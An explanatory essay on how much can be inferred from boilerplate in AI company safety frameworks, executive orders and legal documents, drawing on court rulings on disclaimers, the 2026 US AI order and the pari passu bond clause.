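# How much to infer from boilerplate in AI company policies and official AI documents

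## What boilerplate is and how wording can count as evidence

On June 2, 2026, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which deals with artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity. A provision near the end requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 closes with the same provision, word for word (Federal Register, 2023). So does Trump's order of January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, by then revoked. The two presidents had opposed AI policies, so a reader could not infer either policy from the wording their orders share.

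Boilerplate is text that drafters reuse from document to document with little or no fresh thought about the case at hand. The standard text or earlier document they copy from is a template, and a deviation is a place where a document departs from its template or from its own earlier version. AI companies and governments now publish a great deal of text that is partly boilerplate, in usage policies, contracts, orders, company filings and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Journalists, researchers and officials read these documents to find the institution's position, meaning what it actually holds or intends. How much they can infer from the wording depends a good deal on where it came from.

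The 2026 order contains most of the common forms of boilerplate. "Consistent with applicable law" is a stock phrase, a fixed expression that recurs across many documents. Section 5(c) is a disclaimer, a clause stating that a document does not bind, license or create rights. This one states that the order gives no one "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" to enforce against the government. Section 4 contains a string citation, a list of laws, standards or authorities that doesn't explain what each contributes. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize three sections of the federal criminal code, cited only by number, "and all other applicable Federal criminal laws". The three sections concern identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Removing one of them would change little, because the last item covers every other statute that applies.

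Some wording only looks like boilerplate. Section 3(c) of the order begins with the stock phrase "Nothing in this section shall be construed to", but the rest rules out reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Somebody wrote that second half for this order, and the January 2025 order has nothing like it. A departure from boilerplate can also be purely administrative. The 2026 order ends with a clause that neither earlier order has, but it only charges the cost of publication to the Department of War.

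### Why AI documents share wording

Lawyers start from a precedent, usually the last document of the same type that caused no trouble, and change what they think needs changing. Software now does the same for people who have no lawyer. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a study of privacy policies around the time of Switzerland's new privacy law of 2023, reports that 88.3% of the policies made with one generator, PrivacyBee, contain an identical paragraph on users' rights. These policies disclose a lot and do very well on a measure of transparency, but the credit belongs to whoever wrote the paragraph. A site owner who clicked through the generator may never have read it, and if it goes out of date, it will do so on all those sites at once.

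A second cause is law. SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, in force since January 2026, attaches penalties to a large developer's own published safety framework and lists the topics the framework must cover. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, also lists required topics. Companies that write to the same lists end up with the same headings and sometimes the same sentences. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how such documents change, Zhu (2026) found that one promise in the Frontier Compliance Framework of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, follows the California statute almost verbatim. The promise is to publish justifications within thirty days of any material update. Anthropic also promises a changelog. The statute does not require one, but the EU Code, which Anthropic has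 signed, requires one with each update, so this promise may or may not have been the company's own idea.

Some boilerplate comes from model texts written to be copied. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared the official guidance on AI in schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. Some states reproduce the model guidance of TeachAI, a nonprofit, nearly word for word, and 78% of the documents cite it. Wisconsin presents material as "borrowed from" Washington State. Data privacy and academic integrity, both anchored in law, each appear in 97% of the documents. Memon and colleagues found no relationship between a state's priorities and its demographics, resources or party politics. Widespread copying would produce that result, but so might the small sample, because there were only 36 documents and nearly all the documents address the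 same topics, which left little variation to explain.

The best example of a model text for AI developers is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a complete safety framework written in the voice of an imaginary company. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has released it into the public domain, so anyone may copy from it without credit. METR offered an earlier version in English, French and Chinese. A companion text for smaller developers, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is labelled a "basic template".

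The example framework mixes finished commitments with blanks. One passage commits the imaginary company to testing its model at several points during development, including each doubling of effective computing power, and is followed by the instruction "[Add justification for chosen trigger points.]" The section on harmful manipulation has "Risk tier: …" where the definition of the danger should be, but the list of safety measures below it is already written, ending in "[and so on]". In the August 2025 version, the imagined cyberattacks cause "$X billion" of damage. A company could therefore adopt a commitment before looking for reasons to justify it, or without ever looking for them.

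The November 2025 version has a key marking which passages derive from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither, which is very useful to anyone trying to infer a company's positions from its wording. One criterion for selecting risks is whether the model's conduct, if a human had engaged in it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". METR's footnote traces this wording to SB 53, though in a company's framework it would look like a considered view about machines as culprits. Numerical thresholds can be copied in the same way. METR's August version set a danger level for automated AI research at projects that take human experts eight hours or more, and the November version raised this to forty. Two companies that copied from different versions would have thresholds that differ by a factor of five without any difference of opinion.

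METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how similar the real frameworks have become. It compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. METR looked for nine elements, and the third column below follows from its lists.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
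| Safeguards at deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Updating the policy | 12 | none |

METR adds that each policy is nonetheless unique. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the frameworks describe similar methods but differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and how far their safeguards go. A reader should expect to find a company's own thinking in those differences. The policies share headings in large part because sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish such documents,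 and four more joined them later.

### Four questions for one clause

In one of the excerpts METR collected, Meta's Frontier AI Framework says that if a model reaches the critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated, we will stop development". People ask at least four different questions about a sentence like this, often without noticing when they switch between them.

Readers may want to know what the drafter meant, for example about who decides that a model has reached a threshold and how much mitigation is enough. To find out, they can check earlier drafts and the template, and ask the people who were present when the document was drafted.

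They may want to know what Meta believes, such as whether its leaders think a future model could be too dangerous to build. The sentence is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because seven other companies' policies also contain conditions for halting development, and a company may include one because frameworks are expected to have one.

What Meta will actually do depends on money, competition and who is in charge at the time. Bengio and colleagues report little evidence so far on whether companies keep these commitments, and cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary pledges unevenly. Zhu draws on an older idea from sociology, decoupling, in which an organization keeps the structure it shows outsiders separate from its daily work, which can happen without anyone in the organization lying.

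Finally, what Meta can be held to depends on whether a statute or a contract gives the text legal force, and on the verb used. Zhu ranks commitments from "must" down to "may", and puts plain statements of present practice in the top rank. Discretionary language, which leaves the decision to the author, is near the bottom. For example, xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

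METR's example framework shows how much the answers can differ. Its drafters wrote "we will" throughout and knew what they meant by it, but METR does not hold the position the text expresses. It disclaims any belief that the draft is state-of-the-art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and its index of company frameworks, *Published company policies*, calls METR's drafts "illustrative only". METR also won't carry out the promises and can't be held to them, because they belong to an imaginary company. If a large developer published the same sentences under its own name in California, it could be held to them from that day, regardless of what its staff had believed beforehand.

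Boilerplate can therefore be nearly useless for answering one of these questions and decisive for another. The disclaimer at the end of Trump's order is no evidence of what the administration thinks of AI, but it may be the most important sentence in the order for someone hoping to sue under it.

### The likelihood ratio

For the questions about belief and conduct, there is a standard way to express how much a piece of wording should move a reader. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the wording is if the institution holds the position than if it does not. To use it, turn the starting belief into odds, multiply, and turn the result back into a probability:

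odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The frequencies in the examples that follow are invented. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, on whether an institution holds a position. Its document contains a phrase that 11 in 12 institutions use if they hold the position and 9 in 12 use if they don't. The ratio is 11/12 divided by 9/12, or about 1.22, which moves the odds to 1.22 to 1, a probability of about 55%. Although the phrase fits the position, it raises the reader's estimate by only about five points.

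If 30% of the institutions holding the position would write a given sentence, and 3% of the others would, the ratio is 10, and reading the sentence takes the reader from 50% to about 91%, even though most holders would never write it. The strength of the evidence depends on how the two frequencies compare, so a phrase can be very common among believers and still be poor evidence of belief. The result also depends on the starting point, and a reader who began at 10% would reach only about 53% on the same sentence.

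In practice nobody has the two frequencies, because measuring them would require already knowing which institutions hold the position. But counts like METR's still set an upper limit on the ratio. All twelve policies contain safeguards at deployment, so among these companies the element is equally common in those that hold a given position and those that don't, and its ratio is exactly 1. Eleven contain security for model weights. If six of the twelve companies hold the position, the ratio is highest when all six have this element. The other five policies with it then belong to the six companies that don't hold the position, so the ratio is 6/6 divided by 5/6, or 1.2. Only seven policies include tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, so by the same reasoning that ratio could be as high as 6, enough to take a reader who started at 50% to 86%, though the true ratio could be far lower.

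These counts cover only whether a topic is present. Two companies can both have a clause on halting development but word it very differently. Because a particular wording is rarer than the topic itself, it may have a much higher ratio.

### Copies are not separate witnesses

A common mistake is to count the same text several times because the repetition feels like a pattern. Suppose an analyst finds the same sentence in five of a company's documents and gives it a ratio of 1.5 (the figures are again invented). Counting each copy separately means multiplying five ratios of 1.5, which gives about 7.6 and takes an undecided reader to 88%.

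But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the wording was decided separately for each document. If staff pasted the sentence from the first document into the other four, its probability of appearing in each of those is close to 100% whether or not the company holds the position, so each copy contributes a ratio of 1. The five documents together give a combined ratio of 1.5, and the reader's estimate should stay at 60%.

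Copying is seldom that mechanical, and a decision to leave a sentence in can carry some information. Suppose a company that holds the position would delete the sentence 2% of the time when reusing it, and a company that doesn't would delete it 10% of the time. Each surviving copy then has a ratio of 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.09. Four such copies, combined with the original's ratio of 1.5, raise the reader's estimate to about 68%, which is above 60% but still well below 88%. How much a copy adds depends on how likely someone was to read the sentence and remove it.

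The same caution applies across institutions. Before counting twenty similar documents as twenty opinions, an analyst has to know whether they are copies. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their AI systems, warns that similarities can also arise because authorities face similar administrative problems, draw on the same widely circulating norms, or have few words available for describing AI. The explanation matters because ten agencies count as ten independent opinions if each arrived at the same rule separately, but if they all took their sentence from one statute, they are no more independent than if they had copied each other.

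A document that acknowledges borrowing its wording, as Wisconsin's does, establishes that the text was copied, but a citation alone doesn't. Memon and colleagues, who traced 5,351 references in the school guidance to 328 sources, distinguish adopting another state's text from mentioning it in a footnote or a list of resources. Similarly, 78% of the documents cite TeachAI, but only some of those copy it nearly verbatim. A document can also copy a public-domain text, such as METR's, without citing it.

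### When a missing clause tells more

In the first invented example, 11 in 12 holders of the position used the phrase, and so did 9 in 12 of the others. Leaving it out was therefore a third as common among holders (1 in 12) as among the others (3 in 12), so its absence takes an undecided reader from 50% down to 25%. Finding the phrase raised the belief by only five points. With the rare sentence, finding it has the larger effect, taking the reader from 50% up to 91%. Its absence lowers the belief only to about 42%, since most institutions would not have written it anyway.

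This follows from a general rule of probability. Before opening a document, a reader cannot expect it, on average, to shift their belief in either direction. If a clause appears in nearly every document, seeing it should therefore change the reader's belief very little, and its rare absence should change it more, in the opposite direction. In the school guidance, only one document in 36 omits data privacy, so that omission would be striking. Tribal communities go unmentioned in 86% of the documents, so the few that discuss them stand out.

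An omission is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice when the drafters were clearly thinking about the subject. According to METR, the policies of Amazon, xAI and Naver all set conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Their omission of development is better evidence of a choice than Cohere's, because Cohere's policy has neither kind of condition and, as METR notes, emphasizes risks in particular domains more than catastrophe.

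A reader has to check that an omission is real before giving it much weight. METR counts NVIDIA among the companies without capability thresholds, while Bengio and colleagues list five "risk thresholds" for the same company, based on a score for each model. They use different definitions, so something missing from one table may still be in the policy. The clause may also have moved to another document. Zhu found that when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to the separate compliance document, and its account of the revision did not connect the two. Someone comparing only the old and new frameworks would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the commitments.

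## Court rulings on disclaimers and stock assurances

For decades, judges have decided whether standard wording counts, usually in lawsuits where one side relies on it and the other calls it boilerplate. They decide only what an institution can be held to. But a judge who sets a disclaimer aside has to explain what outweighed it, and that explanation is useful to anyone reading official documents.

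### Two guidance documents from one agency

US agencies generally make binding rules by publishing a draft, inviting public comments and answering them, which can take years. They can issue guidance much faster, because it is only supposed to explain existing rules. So an agency may be tempted to put a new requirement into a guidance document and add a disclaimer that the document isn't binding. Anyone who challenges the document in court has to show that it is "final" action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow.

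The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many of the cases against US agencies, considered a document of this kind in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on the permits that states give to power plants and other sources of air pollution. If the standard for a source required no regular testing, the state had to add some to the permit. In a 19-page guidance document signed in September 1998, two EPA officials also told states to review the testing that existing standards required and to demand more wherever they found it inadequate. A single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so companies had reason to object.

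When power companies and industry groups sued, EPA pointed to the last paragraph of the guidance, which described the policies as "intended solely as guidance" and denied that they were final action or created enforceable rights. Judge Raymond Randolph called this language "boilerplate" and noted that EPA had put it at the end of all its guidance since 1991. That history removes nearly all of the paragraph's value as evidence. If EPA adds it both to guidance it will insist on and to guidance it won't, it doesn't help readers tell which kind they are reading.

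The court looked instead at the rest of the text and at how officials were using it. Randolph wrote that a document is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, handles it like a formal rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. EPA's own brief conceded that its position on the disputed point was settled. EPA also did not dispute that state officials, with the guidance in hand, were insisting on continuous electronic monitoring of smoke, although the existing standard called for a trained observer to look at the plume. Apart from its last paragraph, the document "reads like a ukase", an edict of the Russian tsar: "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." The disclaimer also did not address the companies' complaint, since it denied creating rights and they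 were objecting to obligations.

EPA suggested that the guidance could not be binding because the agency might change it at any time. Randolph replied that the same is true of every law, including the Constitution. The court held that the contested parts were final action and that EPA had used them to widen the 1992 rule without the required public comment. It set aside the whole document.

In 2014 the same court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on another EPA document. *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* concerned surface coal mines in Appalachia, which make nearby streams saltier. EPA had advised its staff to raise the problem with the states that issue water permits, and had recommended a limit on the water's electrical conductivity, which rises with salt. West Virginia, Kentucky and the mining companies sued and won in the lower court. On appeal, Judge (now Justice)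 Brett Kavanaugh held that the guidance was not final action, so nobody could challenge it yet. A company could sue once it was denied a permit because of EPA's objections.

In both cases, the document's title did not match the court's ruling on whether it was final. The coal document was called "Final Guidance", and Kavanaugh acknowledged that one might expect a document with that title to be final, but the court held that it was not. A draft of the 1998 air guidance had "Final" in its title. EPA dropped the word from the signed version, but the court found that version to be final.

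The mining side quoted Randolph's remark about boilerplate. Kavanaugh answered that the earlier court had read the whole document, and that the coal guidance has caveats throughout and no commands. The record was admittedly sparse, but it did not suggest that EPA had applied the guidance as binding. EPA's lawyer told the judges that the guidance had "no legal impact" and that state officials were "free to ignore it".

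That concession is probably better evidence than any of the written caveats. An agency gives up nothing by adding a disclaimer to the end of a document. But once EPA conceded in court that the guidance had no legal force, it could no longer cite the guidance to defend refusing a permit, and would have to justify each refusal as if the guidance did not exist. An agency that was secretly relying on the document as a rule would have been much more reluctant to concede this.

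The two opinions are harder to reconcile on pressure to comply. The mining companies argued that nobody can ignore a recommendation from an agency with the power to block the permit. Kavanaugh accepted that companies might feel they had to conform because "the writing is on the wall", but he found no order compelling them to do anything. Randolph had said that if an agency leads companies to believe they must comply, that is a sign its document is binding. Kavanaugh called this area of law "quite difficult and confused". The disagreement matters a good deal for voluntary arrangements between governments and AI companies.

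### "Consistent with law"

Presidents use a different kind of protective wording called a savings clause, which is meant to keep a document lawful whatever else it contains. The usual one in executive orders is "consistent with applicable law."

In January 2017 President Trump ordered officials to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, cities and counties that refuse to comply with a federal law on sharing immigration information. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued. The legal research service Midpage (2018) quotes the order's savings clause in its summary of the case. Trump's 2026 AI order has a savings clause with the same wording.

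The Justice Department argued that this clause made the order nearly harmless. *San Francisco v. Trump / Santa Clara v. Trump* (2018), a case summary by the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, presents this argument. According to the summary, the order was expressly limited by law, and the department had interpreted it as covering only law enforcement grants that already required recipients to certify compliance, so it would have changed very little.

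Two of three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument. According to the ABA Journal's *9th Circuit rejects government's argument*, Chief Judge Sidney Thomas pointed out that the order exempted grants for law enforcement purposes, which implied that officials should cut all the others. The department was reading the order as applying mainly to the grants that the order exempted. The majority held that a savings clause cannot override clear and specific language, and Thomas attributed the government's interpretation to "a desire to avoid legal consequences". According to Justia's summary of *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the judges found the order unconstitutional because Congress had not authorized anyone to withhold the money, but they lifted the nationwide injunction and sent that part back for more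 findings.

Savings clauses sometimes work. In 2002, in Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh, the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President George W. Bush that restricted union agreements on federally funded construction "to the extent permitted by law". The court reasoned that the order itself required agencies to obey any statute that stopped them from carrying it out. In July 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump's order on mass layoffs of federal workers go ahead for the time being. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed partly because the order required agencies to plan the layoffs "consistent with applicable law". The agencies' actual plans were not yet before the Court.

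Agencies had a lawful way to comply with both the layoff and construction orders. An agency can plan layoffs within the law, for example, but in the Ninth Circuit's view there was no lawful way to do what the sanctuary order plainly demanded. So the same phrase can decide one case and have no effect in another, depending on whether the rest of the document can be followed lawfully.

### Warnings and assurances to investors

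American courts most often consider company boilerplate in securities fraud suits, when a share price falls and investors say the company misled them. Generic warnings do little to protect companies in these suits, but generic assurances rarely make them liable.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields companies from liability for forecasts that turn out wrong. One way to qualify is to attach "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the forecast wrong. In its report on the bill, Congress said that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. A warning that would fit any company doesn't help investors judge a particular one, so a company that relies on it has not done what the law rewards.

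Courts have treated unchanged wording as a sign that a warning is generic. In Slayton v. American Express (2010), investors sued over a forecast that the company's losses on risky bonds would shrink. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the accompanying warning too vague, noting that its wording had stayed the same even after the company received new information about the bonds, so nobody could have tailored it to the forecast. American Express still won because the investors had not shown that its executives actually knew the forecast was false.

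Repeating an old warning can create liability. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. In two later quarterly reports, its parent company, Alphabet, referred investors to its existing list of risks and said there had been no material changes. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed with claims based on those reports, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it has already happened.

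Courts discount stock assurances for a related reason. In Singh v. Cigna (Second Circuit, 2019), shareholders sued the health insurer after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The shareholders cited Cigna's code of ethics, which stressed integrity and compliance, and its annual reports, which mentioned "policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". The court held that no reasonable investor would rely on statements this general. It called the passages from the code of ethics a textbook example of puffery, the legal term for praise too vague to be taken as a factual claim.

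The Cigna judges distinguished an earlier case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams while its plant, according to the investors, was failing to stop serious pollution. Those statements were specific enough to support a suit. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by describing its precautions in detail than by saying how much it cares, which is one reason lawyers prefer general statements of concern.

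The Supreme Court dealt with the same kind of language in Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System (2021). Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Shareholders claimed that these statements had kept the share price artificially high until the public learned of conflicts in the bank's mortgage deals. The Court held that judges deciding whether shareholders can sue as a group must consider how generic a statement is, because a generic statement is less likely to have affected the price, but it did not declare such statements immune. It added that specific bad news may not have corrected an earlier general statement. The Second Circuit reconsidered the case and in 2023 ruled that the shareholders could not proceed as a group.

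By these standards, an AI company's announcement that it takes safety seriously would seldom support an investor's suit, but a statement that it tests its models at every doubling of computing power, like the one in METR's example framework, might support one. The penalties under SB 53 do not depend on whether an investor relied on the company's framework.

### The June 2026 order and what followed

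The rulings on guidance help in interpreting Trump's AI order of June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design "a voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government. The section ends with the disclaimer about mandatory licensing.

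On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing one model's safeguards, which it considered minor. The company disabled both models for every customer because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, sorting users by nationality at short notice would have been nearly impossible.

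Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, describes the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman, in a memo to staff, described the government as approving access customer by customer. The memo makes the arrangement sound much more like a permit than the announcement does. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

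Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026. Conner makes the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that through these steps together the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its agreement shows little about whether it was free to refuse.

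The administration gives a different account, stressing that the framework is voluntary, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. According to CEPA, a foreign policy institute, the White House called the bans on Anthropic's models "a last resort". The White House later lifted them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and lists the action against Anthropic among the administration's "other approaches".

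The disclaimer says only that "this section" doesn't authorize a licensing requirement. It doesn't prohibit one or limit powers that agencies have under other laws. Some critics have overread it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said that the order "explicitly barred" mandatory licensing, and Conner calls the later actions a stark contradiction of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the action against Anthropic most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license. Section 5(a) of the order, boilerplate found in most executive orders, preserves "the authority granted by law" to every department. In June, this standard clause may have mattered more legally than the disclaimer written for this order.

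The disclaimer is also weaker evidence of policy than it looks. Another article in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system, since it invokes no statute that would allow one. If so, the drafters disclaimed a power they didn't have. The clause still shows that they expected people to suspect licensing and wanted to deny it, but officials could have agreed to write it whether they favored or opposed tight control.

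Judging by its text, the order looks more like the coal guidance than the air guidance. It directs agencies, and it tells developers only what they would be able to do. The evidence from conduct is mixed. The states' demands came directly from EPA's air guidance, whereas the directive to Anthropic apparently came from a separate statute. A licensing system would also apply to similar products, but Lawfare reported in an earlier article that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

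OpenAI's conduct is better evidence for Conner. Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the preview to the order and described the preview as a short-term step while the company helps the administration develop the order's framework "and a repeatable process for future model releases". This resembles the last of Randolph's signs, a company that believes it must comply. Under Kavanaugh's opinion it would probably not be enough, because a request doesn't require compliance and feeling pressure doesn't make guidance binding.

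How much the word "voluntary" means depends on why the government acted against Anthropic. If it was punishing the company for going ahead without permission, other developers could reasonably treat the next request as a requirement, and the word would mean about as little as the disclaimer in EPA's last paragraph. If officials were reacting to one suspected flaw, there is much less reason to infer a general requirement. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the cause is disputed. Some people blame Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and others see the action as part of the administration's long quarrel with the company.

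The administration's framework could settle much of this, but it is secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and had not published it when Conner wrote on October 13, so outsiders cannot check whether it reads like a set of recommendations or a decree. The public evidence supports a narrower claim than Conner's, that in June and July 2026 the government controlled the release of particular models from two companies, once by order and once by request.

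This analysis applies the courts' test by analogy and is not a ruling. A real lawsuit would face obstacles that the power companies did not. The test is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers agencies but not the president, and the export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from that act. A challenger might have to rely on the Constitution or wait for an agency to enforce the framework.

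### What the judges left open

The courts in these cases didn't need to find out what the institution believed. When Randolph wrote of EPA's "settled" position, he meant the one its officials would insist on when they reviewed permits. It made no difference whether they thought their disclaimer was honest. The Second Circuit never decided whether Cigna's managers valued integrity, because the suit would have failed even if they didn't. Fraud cases can depend on state of mind, as the American Express case did, but the issue there was whether particular executives knew that a particular forecast was false. Contract cases come closer to examining an institution's beliefs, since judges ask what both sides intended, sometimes when interpreting a clause that neither side had thought about. A court could also find that the June order had become a licensing system in practice without deciding whether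 anyone in the White House had wanted one.

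## Interviews with the lawyers who copy clauses: the pari passu case

Judges mostly interpret boilerplate from its text and seldom hear from the people who put it there. Over about fifteen years, a group of American law professors interviewed lawyers who draft government bonds, often about one sentence that these lawyers kept copying although few could explain it. The professors then compared the answers with the bonds.

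### Equal rank or equal payment

The pari passu clause takes its name from the Latin for "in equal step". *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause*, a post on the law blog Credit Slips, quotes Argentina's version, which promised that the state's payment obligations on the bonds "shall at all times rank at least equally" with its other unsecured foreign debt. Such a promise makes sense for a company, because when a company goes bankrupt, a court sells its assets and creditors of equal rank share the proceeds in proportion to their claims. But no court can liquidate a state, so it is hard to tell what equal rank gives a state's creditors.

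A state that can't pay usually offers its bondholders new bonds worth less than the old ones. Those who refuse and demand full payment are called holdouts. Suppose a state has only $50 million but owes $60 million today to bondholders who accepted such an offer and $40 million to holdouts.

If the clause covers only legal rank, the state can give all $50 million to the bondholders who accepted. The holdouts can still sue for their $40 million, but the state has not broken the pari passu clause unless it makes their claim legally inferior, for example by passing a law. If the clause requires proportional payment, the state has to pay everyone half of what they are owed, with $30 million going to those who accepted and $20 million to the holdouts.

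### Brussels and New York

Peru agreed on new terms with many of its creditors in 1996. Elliott Associates, a hedge fund that had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused the terms. In September 2000, as Peru was about to pay the other creditors through Euroclear, a clearing house in Brussels, Elliott asked a court there to block the payment. The court heard only Elliott's side and granted the request. Peru settled to avoid defaulting on its new bonds.

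Elliott's expert witness, the law professor Andreas Lowenfeld, said that the clause "means what it says". In Lowenfeld's example, a borrower who is short of money can't pay Tom and Dick in full and give Harry whatever is left over. Lee Buchheit, a lawyer for debtor states whose firm represented Argentina, points out in *Boilerplate, Contract Interpretation and Pari Passu* (2017) that Lowenfeld cited no authority for this.

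Argentina stopped paying its bonds in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 it offered to exchange them for new bonds worth less. NML Capital, an affiliate of Elliott, and several other bondholders refused and sued in New York. According to Jones Day's *In Brief* (2012), the holdouts claimed $1.33 billion, and in February 2012 the trial court barred Argentina from paying the new bonds without making corresponding payments to the holdouts. The Second Circuit upheld that ruling in October 2012.

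The trial judge, Thomas Griesa, compared the percentage of what was due that each group was paid, which heavily favored the holdouts. In the example, suppose that $6 million of interest is due on the new bonds, while the holdouts' whole $40 million is overdue. To pay 100% of the interest, the state would also have to pay the holdouts 100%, for a total of $46 million.

*The Vultures vs. The Delinquent Sovereign* (2017) recounts that Griesa extended the order to everyone who helped process the payments because he expected Argentina to ignore it. In 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal, the payment on the new bonds got stuck at a bank, and Argentina defaulted again. In 2016 a new government settled with the main holdouts for several billion dollars.

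This result depended on Argentina's conduct as well as the clause's wording. The National Law Review notes that the Second Circuit found a breach in "the combination of Argentina's executive declarations and legislative enactments". One of those enactments, a 2005 law, forbade the government to settle with holdouts. In December 2016 the trial court confirmed that paying some creditors and not others does not by itself breach the clause. Buchheit takes this as a return to the equal-rank reading, since Argentina had in effect used legislation to rank the holdouts below other creditors.

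The Second Circuit had earlier taken a different approach to standard terms. In Sharon Steel v. Chase Manhattan (1982), a company had sold its business in pieces, and Sharon Steel, which bought what remained, also wanted to take over the company's old low-interest debt. The bonds allowed this only for a buyer of all or substantially all of the assets. The court refused to leave the meaning of that phrase to a jury. It reasoned that bond boilerplate does not reflect the intentions of a particular borrower and lender, and that investors need it to mean the same thing in every bond.

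Buchheit similarly argues that the Argentine courts should have asked what the market understood in 1994, when Argentina adopted its terms. The banks that negotiate a bond expect to own it for only a few hours, and later buyers have no part in drafting it. Buchheit cites a brief from New York's largest banks and forty years in which states routinely paid some equal-ranking creditors and not others. This is good evidence that the market did not think the clause required proportional payment, but weaker evidence of what the market thought the clause did.

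### Why lawyers left it alone

After the Brussels ruling, drafters had an obvious reason to fix the clause. But Gulati and Scott (2013), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that over 90% of the contracts issued afterwards made no attempt to clarify it. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris, asking why nobody had changed the clause when most people thought the court had misread it.

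The interviewers avoided asking what the clause meant, partly because an answer might have hurt a client. Even so, Gulati and Scott report in the book's opening chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, that the vast majority of the lawyers thought the clause made little or no sense for a state borrower. The book's title comes from a partner who said that a junior lawyer at his firm could enter the type of bond, the type of borrower and which side the firm represents into a computer program and have a contract in three and a half minutes.

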